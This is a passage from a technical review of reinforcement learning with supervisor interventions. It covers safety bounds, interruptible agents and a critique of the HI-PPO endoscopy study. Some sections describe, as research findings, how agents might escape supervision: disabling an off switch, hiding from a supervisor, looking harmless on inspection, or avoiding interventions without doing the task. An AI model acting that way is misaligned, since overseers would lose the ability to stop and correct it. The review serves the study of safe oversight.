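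The failure bound is much more demanding. An optimisation error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is one ten-thousandth of the highest possible return, but it adds one percentage point to the bound on the probability of failure. If PPO ends up one point short of the best return, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. A threshold $\eta$ of 0.01 also adds $0.01/0.01 = 1$, or 100%. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for a neural network on a realistic task, because the best possible return is unknown.

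### What a larger penalty buys

For a penalty of any size $b$, Wagener and colleagues prove a more general version:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \left(b + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)P_G(\pi^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar V^{\pi'} + \frac{\varepsilon}{b}.$$

Here $\pi'$ is the trained policy with the gate still in place.

The performance bound holds because an intervention reduces the comparison policy's return by the penalty $b$ plus, at most, all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The failure bound depends on the probability $p$ that the trained policy triggers the gate. The policy loses $bp$ in penalties on average, which it could avoid by choosing permitted actions. Its total shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$, so $p$ is at most $\varepsilon/b$. By the crash inequality, removing the gate adds at most $p$, and therefore at most $\varepsilon/b$, to the risk of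 failure.

The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, an optimisation error of 0.01 and a 0.01 probability that the best policy triggers the gate.

| Penalty | Return lost to the gate, at most | Added probability of failure, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.01% |

For a penalty of 1, the loss is 1.01 instead of 2 because the simpler theorem rounds up. Larger penalties seem to have little downside because the agent already loses up to 100 points of future reward when the episode ends. In practice, the optimisation error doesn't stay at 0.01, since a large penalty makes the gradient noisier and the task harder to learn.

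### Why every blocked state needs a permitted action

The argument for the failure bound depends on the agent always being able to replace a blocked action with a permitted one. Wagener and colleagues show that when it can't, the best policy learned with the gate can be unsafe without it. Suppose an agent can turn left and earn nothing, or turn right and earn 1, but the right turn leads to a room where the gate blocks every action. With a penalty of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, turning right is worth $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, more than the 0 from turning left. The best policy therefore always turns right, which leads to the unsafe state once the gate is removed.

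No fixed penalty is large enough for every task. A penalty above 1.01 would solve this case, but if 230 steps separate the reward from the room, discounting shrinks even a penalty of 10 to less than 1, and the agent turns right again.

SAILR's gate meets the condition automatically if its threshold is zero or more, because the least risky action available is never riskier than what the backup policy would do. This holds only when the agent can choose the backup's actions itself. The agent can't use an external kill switch itself, so the designer must check separately that the agent can always avoid triggering it.

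A gate that depends only on the state can easily violate the condition. If a supervisor takes over whenever the drone is within half a metre of a pillar, no tilt angle is acceptable there. Wang and colleagues' simulated supervisor was a gate of this kind. An agent can still learn to avoid such zones, but only if the penalty outweighs the reward it collects on the way in.

### The experiments with PPO

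Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, with PPO as the learning algorithm. They compared it with three methods based on constrained Markov decision processes.

The point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The backup policy braked. The gate estimated risk with a neural network, an accurate model of the robot, or a model with half the robot's true mass. Over ten random seeds, all three versions beat the comparison methods on return and safety after training, and had fewer violations during training.

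The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. The researchers ran each method with eight seeds and two kinds of gate.

The simple gate used an accurate model to predict the robot's height one step ahead, and intervened if the height would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. It allowed no violations during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without it. This is probably because a robot that is already falling may have no action that keeps it in range on the next step, so the agent can't avoid the intervention at that point. The penalty of 0.1 was apparently too small to make the agent avoid the fall earlier. The lack of violations in training also depended on the simulator, because the backup policy was to reset the robot, which is impossible with a real robot in mid-fall.

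The other gate planned 16 steps ahead, so it could intervene while a violation was still avoidable. It allowed a few violations in training, but orders of magnitude fewer than the comparison methods, and the policies trained with it were consistently safe afterwards. Choosing between the gates by training violations alone would have meant picking the one whose policies were less safe after training.

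When Wagener and colleagues varied the penalty, larger values lowered the return and improved safety after training, as the bounds predict. Any penalty above zero was enough to make the agent safe with the planning gate, but the simple gate required a fairly large one.

These results depend on a safety margin. The point-robot gates and the planning gate counted risk as rising as the robot approached the limit, before the robot crossed it. Without this margin, only the point-robot gate with an accurate model still gave both high returns and safe training. The gate with the wrong mass allowed many more violations, and the final policy was less safe and earned lower returns.

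The good results for the neural-network and planning gates are also experimental, and the theorem does not guarantee them. The gates' thresholds were 0.08 and 0.2, respectively. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these alone put the failure bound at 8 and 20, far above the maximum probability of 1. The neural-network gate learned from ten million simulated examples spread evenly over states and actions, including dangerous ones, and a real robot could not collect such data safely.

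### When the gate is a person

A human supervisor can break several of SAILR's assumptions. The gate must judge each action before it is taken, but a person watching a drone reacts to the result. By then the drone may have no permitted action left, as with the simple half-cheetah gate.

The backup must also be safe from the starting states. Human rescues sometimes fail, and so do rescues by programs that imitate people. The supervisor's judgement of risk must also be accurate almost everywhere, because small errors add up over time. If the supervisor underestimates the risk by 0.001 per step, the term with $\sigma$ adds $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$, or ten percentage points, to the failure bound.

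Unnecessary interventions affect the performance bound instead. Suppose a supervisor also steps in when progress is slow or a manoeuvre looks unusual, and the best policy would trigger such an intervention with probability 0.2. With a penalty of 1, the general bound then allows a loss of about 20 points out of 100. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor intervenes according to a fixed rule, but people are less consistent than that.

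The crash inequality still holds, because it requires only that the supervised and unsupervised flights are identical until the first intervention. The designer can therefore test the policy by freezing it, running it under supervision, and counting the flights with an intervention or a crash. If there are none in 100 flights, the unsupervised crash rate under the same conditions is below 3% at the 95% confidence level. The test works even if the supervisor is overconfident, because any crash they fail to prevent is counted. But showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 flights without an intervention or a crash.

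### Supervisors with limited skill

A supervisor may be able to prevent disasters without being especially good at the task. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) study how such a supervisor affects training. They call the supervisor the teacher and the agent the student. The teacher in their experiments is a program.

Their first result concerns the states in the training data. Let $d_{\text{mix}}$ and $d_\theta$ be the shares of time that the mixed policy and the agent alone spend in each state. Then

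$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_\theta\rVert_1 \le \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_{\text{sup}}(\cdot\mid s) - \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1 .$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, so both norms lie between 0 and 2. The expectation is over states that the mixed policy visits, and $\beta$ is an intervention rate weighted toward states where the two policies differ a lot.

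With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and an average policy difference of 0.5, the bound is about 0.5, so the agent could spend up to a quarter of its time in different states when the supervisor leaves. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound exceeds 2 and is uninformative. PPO's probability ratio doesn't correct for this shift, so the data represent unsupervised running only once interventions are rare.

The remaining results depend on when the supervisor intervenes. Under an action-based rule, the supervisor takes over when the agent would act differently from the supervisor. Xue and colleagues prove that the return of the mixed policy can then fall below or exceed the supervisor's own return by only a bounded amount. They illustrate the drawback of the upper limit with a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The agent wants to overtake, but the cautious supervisor prefers to follow and overrides it every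 time, so the training data never contain a successful overtake.

Under a value-based rule, the supervisor takes over only if the agent's choice would be clearly worse in the long run:

$$V^{\text{sup}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\,Q^{\text{sup}}(s,a) > \kappa .$$

The values assume that the supervisor controls the car from then on, and $\kappa$ is the tolerated loss. If overtaking has a good expected outcome, the supervisor allows it. The return of the mixed policy then has a floor but no ceiling tied to the supervisor:

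$$J_{\text{mix}} \ge J_{\text{sup}} - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\kappa}{1-\gamma} .$$

For safety, Xue and colleagues subtract $w$ times the safety cost from the reward before applying the same rule. This limits the expected total cost of training:

$$C_{\text{mix}} \le C_{\text{sup}} + \frac{(1-\beta)\,\kappa}{w\,(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J_{\text{mix}} - J_{\text{sup}}}{w} .$$

The last term lets the agent cause more harm if it also earns more reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.01$, $w = 10$ and very few interventions, a mixed policy that earns 5 points more than the supervisor may incur up to $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$ units more cost. A designer who wants strict safety therefore needs a large $w$. SAILR's gate avoids this trade-off by comparing only risks.

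These return and cost bounds cover the agent and supervisor together, so they describe safety during training. They apply to the agent alone only approximately, and only when interventions are rare. In the experiments, agents trained with the value-based rule earned more reward than their imperfect supervisors in new test environments. Those experiments used an off-policy algorithm, but the intervention rule doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. A PPO designer could likewise instruct human supervisors to tolerate unfamiliar actions and step in only when the likely outcome is clearly worse than what they could achieve themselves.

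### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

An agent can learn to avoid every intervention and still fail at its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor presses an emergency stop if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only from these stops avoided them by staying away from the ground, and never landed.

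The paper explains this geometrically. Every policy spends a discounted share of its time on each state-action pair. With these shares as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The expected amount of intervention is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies with the least expected intervention form a corner, an edge or a whole flat side.

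If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy, only that policy avoids interventions, so avoiding them is the same as doing the task perfectly. A supervisor who blocks only one bad action in one state leaves a huge set of policies that avoid interventions, many of them bad. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that avoid interventions. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among those policies is best for every possible reward.

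Something else must therefore pick the policy. Their method, RIFT, starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the agent stays close to $\pi_0$. The comparison was with RLIF, an earlier method that only avoids interventions. The simulated supervisor stopped the lander when the lander's action was much worse than an expert's.

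| Behaviour of the simulated supervisor | Successful landings, RLIF | Successful landings, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| Eight steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| 80% chance of a false stop per flight | 47% | 92% |
| 99% chance of a false stop per flight | 59% | 61% |

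The figures for RLIF vary by about 20 percentage points either way, but the difference is clear in most rows. Frequent false stops hurt RIFT most because they end flights before the lander reaches the later stages. No human took part, and much of RIFT's success comes from its starting policy, which had learned from expert demonstrations. RIFT barely improved a starting policy trained only on interventions.

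PPO usually has a task reward, which can play the same role as $\pi_0$. For example, rewarding a lander for landing favors policies that approach the ground. PPO's own limit on policy changes is no substitute for $\pi_0$, because it compares each new policy with the previous one rather than with a trusted starting point, so the policy can end up far from where it began after many updates.

A starting policy doesn't make up for gaps in the supervision either. When the supervisor reacted only to the lander's horizontal movement and never signalled the danger of hitting the ground, RIFT sometimes crashed.

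Pronovost and colleagues also found that treating each intervention as the true end of the episode was enough to teach the agent to avoid interventions, even without a penalty. In that test the agent's success rate collapsed, so they let the critic estimate the future reward after a stop as if the flight had continued. SAILR instead treats a stop as final, because its failure bound relies on the agent losing all future reward. A PPO designer has to choose between the two, and many software libraries record the choice as a "terminated" or "truncated" label.

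### Avoiding the supervisor instead of the harm

SAILR treats every intervention as something the agent should learn to avoid. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, want the agent to learn nothing from interventions. They describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. The average reward for a trip drops to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. This gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors, even though it did nothing wrong and the designer considers the outdoor work more important. In the worst case, such an agent might learn to disable the off switch.

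Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its policy, after any number of interruptions, still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning has this property, while Sarsa, a related method that uses the next action actually taken, needs a small change to gain it.

The proof requires that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so some interruptions must fail. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of failure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state. With the schedule's constant set to 1, that chance is still 1% after 10,000 visits. This may be acceptable when an interruption keeps a robot out of the rain, but not when it stops a drone heading towards a person.

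Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to interventions that depend on the agent's policy, and sort learning methods by what they optimise.

| What the method optimises | Example | Adapts to interventions? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward actually received | Evolution strategies | Yes |
| Value, assuming the best next action | Q-learning | No |
| Value, with the next action drawn from the agent's policy | One version of Sarsa | No |
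| Value, with the next action as executed | Another version of Sarsa | Yes |

The two versions of Sarsa show that the difference between the methods is not whether they are on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways to escape supervision. An agent can move to situations where the supervisor has less control, for instance by hiding or disabling a switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor finds it acceptable, for example by making a neural network look harmless on inspection. Methods that maximise total reward have an incentive to do both.

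PPO belongs with these methods when the log records proposed actions, although this is an inference from the theory and neither paper proves a result about PPO. In principle, a designer could make a policy-gradient method ignore interventions by giving it a critic that estimates what would happen if the agent's own actions always went through. But the critic can't learn the consequences of an action that the supervisor always blocks unless it has a simulator, a model or some failed interventions to learn from.

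An agent that ignores interventions may be unsafe once the supervisor leaves. If the supervisor prevents every crash and the agent learns nothing from being stopped, it may never learn that flying at a pillar is harmful. The designer then has to teach it the danger another way, such as with a simulated crash or an explicit penalty for getting too close.

For a drone with a narrow task, learning from interventions is probably the better choice, as long as the drone can avoid interventions only by flying safely. SAILR's theorem represents this condition with $\sigma$, which must be at least as large as the worst error in any state the agent might reach. A low average error isn't enough, because an agent can exploit the states where the error is large, as the Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues did.

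## HI-PPO, an endoscopy algorithm examined in full

Doctors look for cancer by pushing a colonoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip, through the bowel. In 0.1% to 0.3% of cases, it perforates the bowel wall on the way in. *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO to train an agent that steers a simulated robotic colonoscope while a person watches and can take over. Its algorithm, HI-PPO, combines an intervention penalty, imitation of the human's corrections, replay of old data and an automatic safety rule. The current version of the paper, from April 2025, differs from the 2024 version in the algorithm and the tests.

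### The task and the keyboard

The robot bends the tip of the colonoscope up, down, left or right, and two friction wheels push the tube forward or pull it back. Tan and colleagues modeled the colon in Unity, a game engine, and divided it into six segments from the rectum to the cecum, where the large bowel begins. They placed waypoints along the route with advice from clinicians. In the 2024 version, the reward at each step is the sum of a position score, based on the distance to the waypoints, and an orientation score, based on how well the tip lines up with the route.

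A human supervisor takes over with a keyboard, and the supervisor's action replaces the agent's. Supervisors were meant to step in both when the agent acted unsafely and when it got stuck. The penalty for an intervention is the same whether the agent was stuck or pressing against the bowel wall.

The 2024 version also includes a hand-written steering procedure with no learned policy. It moves towards the farthest point visible in the camera image, and if it finds none, it bends the tip in up to four directions to search. Tan and colleagues do not explain how this procedure shares control with the neural network, so it is hard to tell how much of the steering the agent had to learn.

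### A penalty attached to the human's action

With $g_t = 1$ on steps under human control, HI-PPO's reward equation is

$$r_t^{\text{new}} = r_t - 2.5\,(1-g_{t-1})\,g_t ,$$

which charges the penalty only at the onset of an intervention. The pseudocode instead subtracts 2.5 on every supervised step, which makes long takeovers much more costly and could easily teach the agent different behaviour.

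The code could show which rule the experiments used, but it is not public. Tan and colleagues describe it as available in the 2024 version, whereas they promise on their project page to release it once the paper is published.

HI-PPO's equation is probably the intended version, since the paper describes the penalty as applying to the first intervention in a sequence. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) built an off-policy driving algorithm from very similar parts and explained why they penalized only the onset of an intervention. After that, the human is choosing the actions, so the states that follow are not evidence of the agent's mistakes. Their pseudocode matches their equation.

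A more serious problem is that HI-PPO stores the penalised reward with the human's action, so the penalty applies to the correction instead of the mistake. This happens with any log of executed actions, but in HI-PPO it also works against the imitation term, which is meant to make the correction more likely.

Suppose the imitation term has the correct sign and a weight $w$, and the actions are discrete. At the start of an update, when PPO's probability ratio is 1, a supervised step contributes

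$$(\hat A_t + w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{human}} \mid s_t).$$

If the penalty lowers the advantage from 0 to $-2.5$ and $w$ is 1, the sum is $-1.5$, and the update makes the human's correction less likely. The imitation term outweighs the penalty only if $w$ is greater than 2.5. A critic that predicts the penalty would make the advantage less negative, and clipping would limit the change in each update, but the penalty would still never make the correction more likely.

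Wu and colleagues also store the penalised reward with the human's action, but their policy learns from human-controlled steps only by imitation, so the penalty can affect it only through the critic. When the same penalty is added to PPO's reward, it can directly affect the probability of the human's action. HI-PPO could avoid the conflict by storing both actions at the onset of an intervention, attaching the penalty to the agent's proposed action and using the human's action only for imitation.

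### An imitation term with an uncertain sign

The 2024 version adds this "similarity" to PPO's objective, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{sim} = -\sum_a a_t^{\text{human}}(a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t).$$

Here $a_t^{\text{human}}(a)$ is 1 for the action the human chose and 0 for the others, so the sum reduces to $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{human}} \mid s_t)$. This cross-entropy measures disagreement. It is 0.11 if the policy gives the human's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. PPO maximises its objective, so a positive $\alpha$ trains the agent to avoid what the human did. The term works as described only if $\alpha$ is negative.

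The 2025 version uses a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The sign of its weight is still unclear because the paper uses the same symbol for another quantity. The agent would again learn to differ from the human if the weight were positive, and to copy the human if it were negative. The trained agent performed well, so the code probably had the right sign.

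The divergence also needs a probability distribution for the human, but a key press gives only a single action. If the human's distribution puts all its probability on that action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent to the human is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)} .$$

This is infinite if the agent gives any probability to another key, because the denominator is then zero. Swapping the two distributions gives $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{human}} \mid s_t)$, the finite cross-entropy of the 2024 version. For continuous actions, such as a bending angle, neither order works, and the squared difference used by Wu and colleagues is simpler.

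The 2024 objective also averages the imitation term over all steps, although there is no human action to imitate while the agent is in control. Multiplying the term by $g_t$ would correct this.

### Replaying old steps with PPO

Prioritised replay stores past steps in a buffer and samples the most useful ones more often. In the algorithm by Wu and colleagues, a step gets high priority if the critic's prediction for it was far off. A human-controlled step gets extra priority if the critic rates the human's action above the one the agent would now take. This helps an off-policy method make good use of scarce human corrections.

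If PPO's replay buffer returns some actions more often than the policy chose them, the average advantage in the update shifts even though the policy hasn't changed, as it did with the other pilot's data in the pillar example. The algorithm can correct this by giving less weight to the steps it draws more often. Wu and colleagues offer such a correction as an option for their critic.

PPO can use replay under certain conditions. Montenegro and colleagues keep only the data from a few recent rounds and store the probability that the policy at the time gave each action. Their theoretical bound includes a penalty for differences between the policies from those rounds. Updating the current policy can't reduce this penalty, so they recommend keeping those policies close together. Most of the earlier replay variants they review also recalculate the old advantages with the current critic. One of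 these, PTR-PPO, uses prioritised replay.

None of these conditions covers a human's key presses, which the old network did not choose and which may take the endoscope to places the agent rarely reaches. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021) criticises earlier attempts to add old data to PPO for ignoring this shift in the data, because ignoring it invalidates PPO's theoretical support. HI-PPO's replay may still work in practice, but the usual arguments for PPO's stability do not apply to it.

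### The rule that halts and retracts the endoscope

HI-PPO also has a safety rule that needs no human. When the endoscope loses its target, the rule can halt the endoscope or retract it along stored positions. The rule is an automatic gate with its own backup policy, so if it stays on after training, a test measures the learned policy and the rule together.

The rule's settings include a standstill of five seconds and a retraction over 50 positions. If the software stores ten positions a second, 50 positions cover five seconds, so after a full standstill the last 50 would all be the same and retracing them would not move the endoscope. In that case, the rule would need to skip repeated positions or use a longer history.

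### The test and its results

According to the 2025 version, Tan and colleagues trained the agents on two simulated colons, selected the best policies and tested them on a third. The comparison included ordinary PPO, a constrained PPO with a limit on unsafe behaviour, and a human expert. Trajectory error is the average distance between the endoscope's path and a reference path, which in the 2024 version is the colon's centre line.

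| | Mean trajectory error (mm) | Safety score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 14.14 | 0.732 |
| Constrained PPO | 10.70 | 0.783 |
| HI-PPO | 8.02 | 0.862 |
| Human expert | 8.03 | 0.885 |

HI-PPO's trajectory error was 43% lower than ordinary PPO's and practically the same as the expert's. Its safety score closed 85% of the gap between ordinary PPO and the expert. The expert's safety score was still slightly better, so steering safely involves more than following the centre line.

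Testing in one colon, even repeatedly, reveals little about how the agent would cope with differences between patients. Selecting the best policies also makes the results look better than a typical training run. If five runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than their mean. Selection favours methods whose results vary more between runs, even if every method gets the same selection.

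The 2024 version describes a single colon, 929 mm long, and lists the error for each segment.

| Segment | Length (mm) | Ordinary PPO, error (mm) | HI-PPO, error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum | 64 | 4.69 | 2.35 |
| Sigmoid | 377 | 33.38 | 16.15 |
| Descending | 132 | 17.97 | 9.27 |
| Transverse | 153 | 9.00 | 8.35 |
| Ascending | 136 | 15.80 | 8.44 |
| Cecum | 67 | 3.98 | 3.60 |

The last two columns average 14.14 and 8.03, which match the 2025 results to within rounding. The 2025 averages therefore seem to come from the same test runs, even though the two versions describe the experiment differently. The 2024 version may have left out the two training colons.

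About 90% of the difference in the averages comes from the sigmoid, descending and ascending segments. In the transverse colon and the cecum, HI-PPO was less than 1 mm better, while the errors had standard deviations of about 2 to 7 mm. The averages give the short cecum as much weight as the long sigmoid. Weighting the segments by length gives an average error of 20.5 mm for ordinary PPO and 10.9 mm for HI-PPO, so HI-PPO is better overall with either average.

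### Unequal training settings

The two agents differed in batch size as well as human help. In the 2024 version, HI-PPO used a batch of 64 steps for each parameter update, while ordinary PPO used 1,024. With the default buffer of 10,240 steps in Unity's learning software, one pass through the data gives HI-PPO 160 updates and ordinary PPO 10.

Unity's *Training Configuration File*, a guide to its training settings, recommends batch sizes of 32 to 512 for discrete actions and 512 to 5,120 for continuous ones. Tan and colleagues say their imitation term suits discrete action spaces. If the endoscope's actions were discrete, HI-PPO's batch size was within the recommended range and ordinary PPO's was twice the upper limit.

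HI-PPO also had a stronger incentive to explore. The setting "beta", which Unity defines as the strength of a bonus for random behaviour, was 0.005 for HI-PPO (the software's default) and 0.0005 for ordinary PPO. Tan and colleagues present human intervention as a way to improve PPO's poor exploration, but their ordinary PPO agent had only a tenth of the default bonus. They report choosing the settings by a systematic search, which may explain why the settings differ, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of the human from the effect of the settings.

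### How the safety score is built

The 2024 safety score starts at 1 and falls with each near miss and collision:

$$S = 1 - \left(0.3\,\frac{n_{\text{near}}}{N} + 0.7\,\frac{n_{\text{collision}}}{N}\right).$$

Here $n_{\text{near}}$ is the number of measurements with a distance below 5 mm, $n_{\text{collision}}$ is the number of collisions, and $N$ is the total number of measurements. A journey with 200 measurements below 5 mm and 50 collisions in 1,000 measurements scores $1 - (0.06 + 0.035) = 0.905$. Tan and colleagues treated a score above 0.90 as especially secure, so this journey would qualify despite its 50 collisions.

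Waiting also improves the score. If the same endoscope then waits in the middle of the passage for another 1,000 measurements, its score rises to 0.953, even though the wait prevents no collisions. An agent that halts often could score higher for this reason.

The 2025 score adds a term for collision force, which uses a threshold $F_{\text{thr}}$ that the paper does not define. The term divides by the number of collisions, so it reflects how hard a typical collision was. An extra gentle collision can therefore improve this part of the score, and a journey without collisions causes a division by zero unless the program handles that case separately.

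The gap between the average scores of HI-PPO and ordinary PPO grew from 0.036 in 2024 (0.948 versus 0.912) to 0.130 in 2025 under the new formula. If the test runs are the same, as the trajectory errors suggest, most of HI-PPO's apparent safety advantage comes from the change in formula. Even the human expert scores below 0.90 under the new formula.

Tan and colleagues write that HI-PPO had fewer collisions in the rectum than ordinary PPO and SAC, an off-policy algorithm, but they report 10 collisions for HI-PPO, 6 for ordinary PPO and 10 for SAC. Their safety scores for the same segment are 0.77 for HI-PPO, 0.58 for ordinary PPO and 0.55 for SAC. If the counts are right, HI-PPO collided more often than ordinary PPO and scored higher for other reasons, such as gentler contact. Its collision forces in the rectum were mostly between 2.0 and 2.8 newtons, compared with 3.5 to 5.0 for ordinary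 PPO. The result is clearer in the sigmoid, where HI-PPO had 8 collisions and ordinary PPO had 29.

These figures cover only the tip of the endoscope. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the rest of the tube can also press against the bowel wall. Their simulated bowel also does not deform when touched, so the forces are only a rough guide to those in a patient.

### What the study establishes about intervention

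Tan and colleagues tested the contributions of HI-PPO's parts in an ablation study, but its table reports only trajectory error. The study therefore can't show whether the intervention penalty reduced collisions, which was the reason for adding it. It also doesn't test the halt-and-retract rule separately. Tan and colleagues credit the lower collision forces partly to HI-PPO's built-in safety mechanism, so some of the safety gain may not come from what the agent learned from a human.

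Even the trajectory errors are hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues report an error of 13.75 mm for the full method in the descending colon and call this a 23.5% improvement over single modules, but the 2024 table gives 9.27 mm for the same method and segment. If 13.75 mm is a 23.5% improvement, the starting error was 17.97 mm, which is exactly the error of ordinary PPO in the 2024 table. The percentage may therefore compare the full method with an agent that had none of the modules.

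The study does not report how many times people intervened or how many hours they spent supervising. Without these numbers, readers cannot tell whether the agent needed less help as training went on, or whether its advantage over ordinary PPO was worth the human effort. Li and colleagues, by contrast, reported how many steps the human controlled in their driving experiments and how long training took.

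The results are reasonable evidence that PPO with human takeovers and several other additions can produce a policy that steers through a simulated colon about as accurately as an expert. They don't establish that the interventions were responsible, and they provide almost no evidence about the penalty. Testing the penalty would require giving every agent the same batch size, exploration bonus, human corrections and halt-and-retract rule, varying only the penalty, and counting collisions on several new colons.

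## How off-policy methods use the same interventions

Human corrections are scarce. If a robot takes ten steps a second and its supervisor controls 5% of them, an hour of training yields 1,800 corrected steps. PPO would use each one for a few passes and then discard it. An off-policy method can keep all 1,800 in a replay buffer. If each parameter update draws 128 of them at random, 10,000 updates will use each correction about 700 times on average. This is a major reason much recent work on real robots uses off-policy methods.

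### One takeover in HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL, which several later studies extend or use as a comparison. It handles a takeover as follows:

1. The operator takes control with a SpaceMouse. The software stores each human-controlled step (state, executed action, reward and next state) in two buffers. One holds the robot's online experience. The other starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The agent's own steps go only into the online buffer. Every training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so the corrections keep appearing even when the agent's steps vastly outnumber them.
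2. The critic learns the value of the executed action by minimising
$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$
Here $\bar Q$ is a separate, more stable copy of the critic. The reward $r$ is 1 when an image classifier recognises success and 0 otherwise.
3. The policy update favours actions with a high $Q$, plus a bonus for keeping the policy varied.

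Suppose the robot is about to push a memory module against the edge of its slot, and the critic gives that push a value of 0.3. The operator instead shifts the gripper sideways, to a state where the current policy's actions are worth 0.8 on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the shift is $0.99 \times 0.8 \approx 0.79$, so the critic learns to rate the shift above the push, and the policy update makes the shift more likely. If the shift had led to a state worth only 0.2, the policy would have kept pushing, because HIL-SERL favors a correction only when the critic rates it above the policy's own action.

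The value update also needs no probability ratio. It estimates the value of the action the robot executed, whether the policy or the operator chose it, so the operator's action probabilities don't need to be known.

The target is computed as if the policy, rather than the operator, chooses the next action. The agent's last step before a takeover is therefore credited with what the policy would have achieved from there, not with the operator's success. With an accurate critic, the agent has no reason to provoke a rescue, as Langlois and Everitt's analysis predicts. It also has no direct reason to avoid takeovers, because HIL-SERL doesn't penalize interventions.

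Critics are rarely accurate early in training, though. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn that if operators keep making long interventions that end in success, the critic overestimates values and training can become unstable. In their experiments, interventions were long at first and became shorter as the policy improved.

"Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning" reports policies for 12 tasks, such as fitting parts into a computer and assembling furniture. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Most needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took six. On the ten tasks that used live corrections, HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections, averaged a 54% success rate with the same number of episodes and a similar amount of human help.

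An ablation on two of these tasks tested the corrections separately.

| Training | Memory module inserted | Car dashboard assembled |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% |
| No human data | 0% | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 29% | 41% |

The version without corrections had about ten times the usual number of demonstrations, so the corrections did more than add human data. They showed the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, which successful demonstrations rarely do.

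Later systems store corrections in similar ways. Johannsmeier and Narang also put each correction in both buffers. *EXPO-FT* (2026) sends human-controlled steps to a replay buffer while fine-tuning a much larger robot model. Its intervention rate fell to zero as the robot learned the task.

### RLIF: the intervention as the reward

HIL-SERL needs a task reward, and someone has to train a success classifier to provide it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use the intervention itself as the reward:

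$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the supervisor intervenes at step } t+1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

RLIF penalises the agent's action just before the takeover, which avoids HI-PPO's mistake of penalising the correction. The human's steps also go into the replay buffer, so the critic can learn what happens after other actions.

RLIF is based on the idea that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a car trained to copy the driver learns to brake hard. RLIF instead trains the car to avoid interventions, so it can learn to stay out of such situations.

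To test this, Luo, Dong and colleagues built simulated supervisors with separate skills for acting and judging. One policy chose the corrections, and a value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ decided when they were necessary. The supervisor intervened with a probability of about 0.95 if

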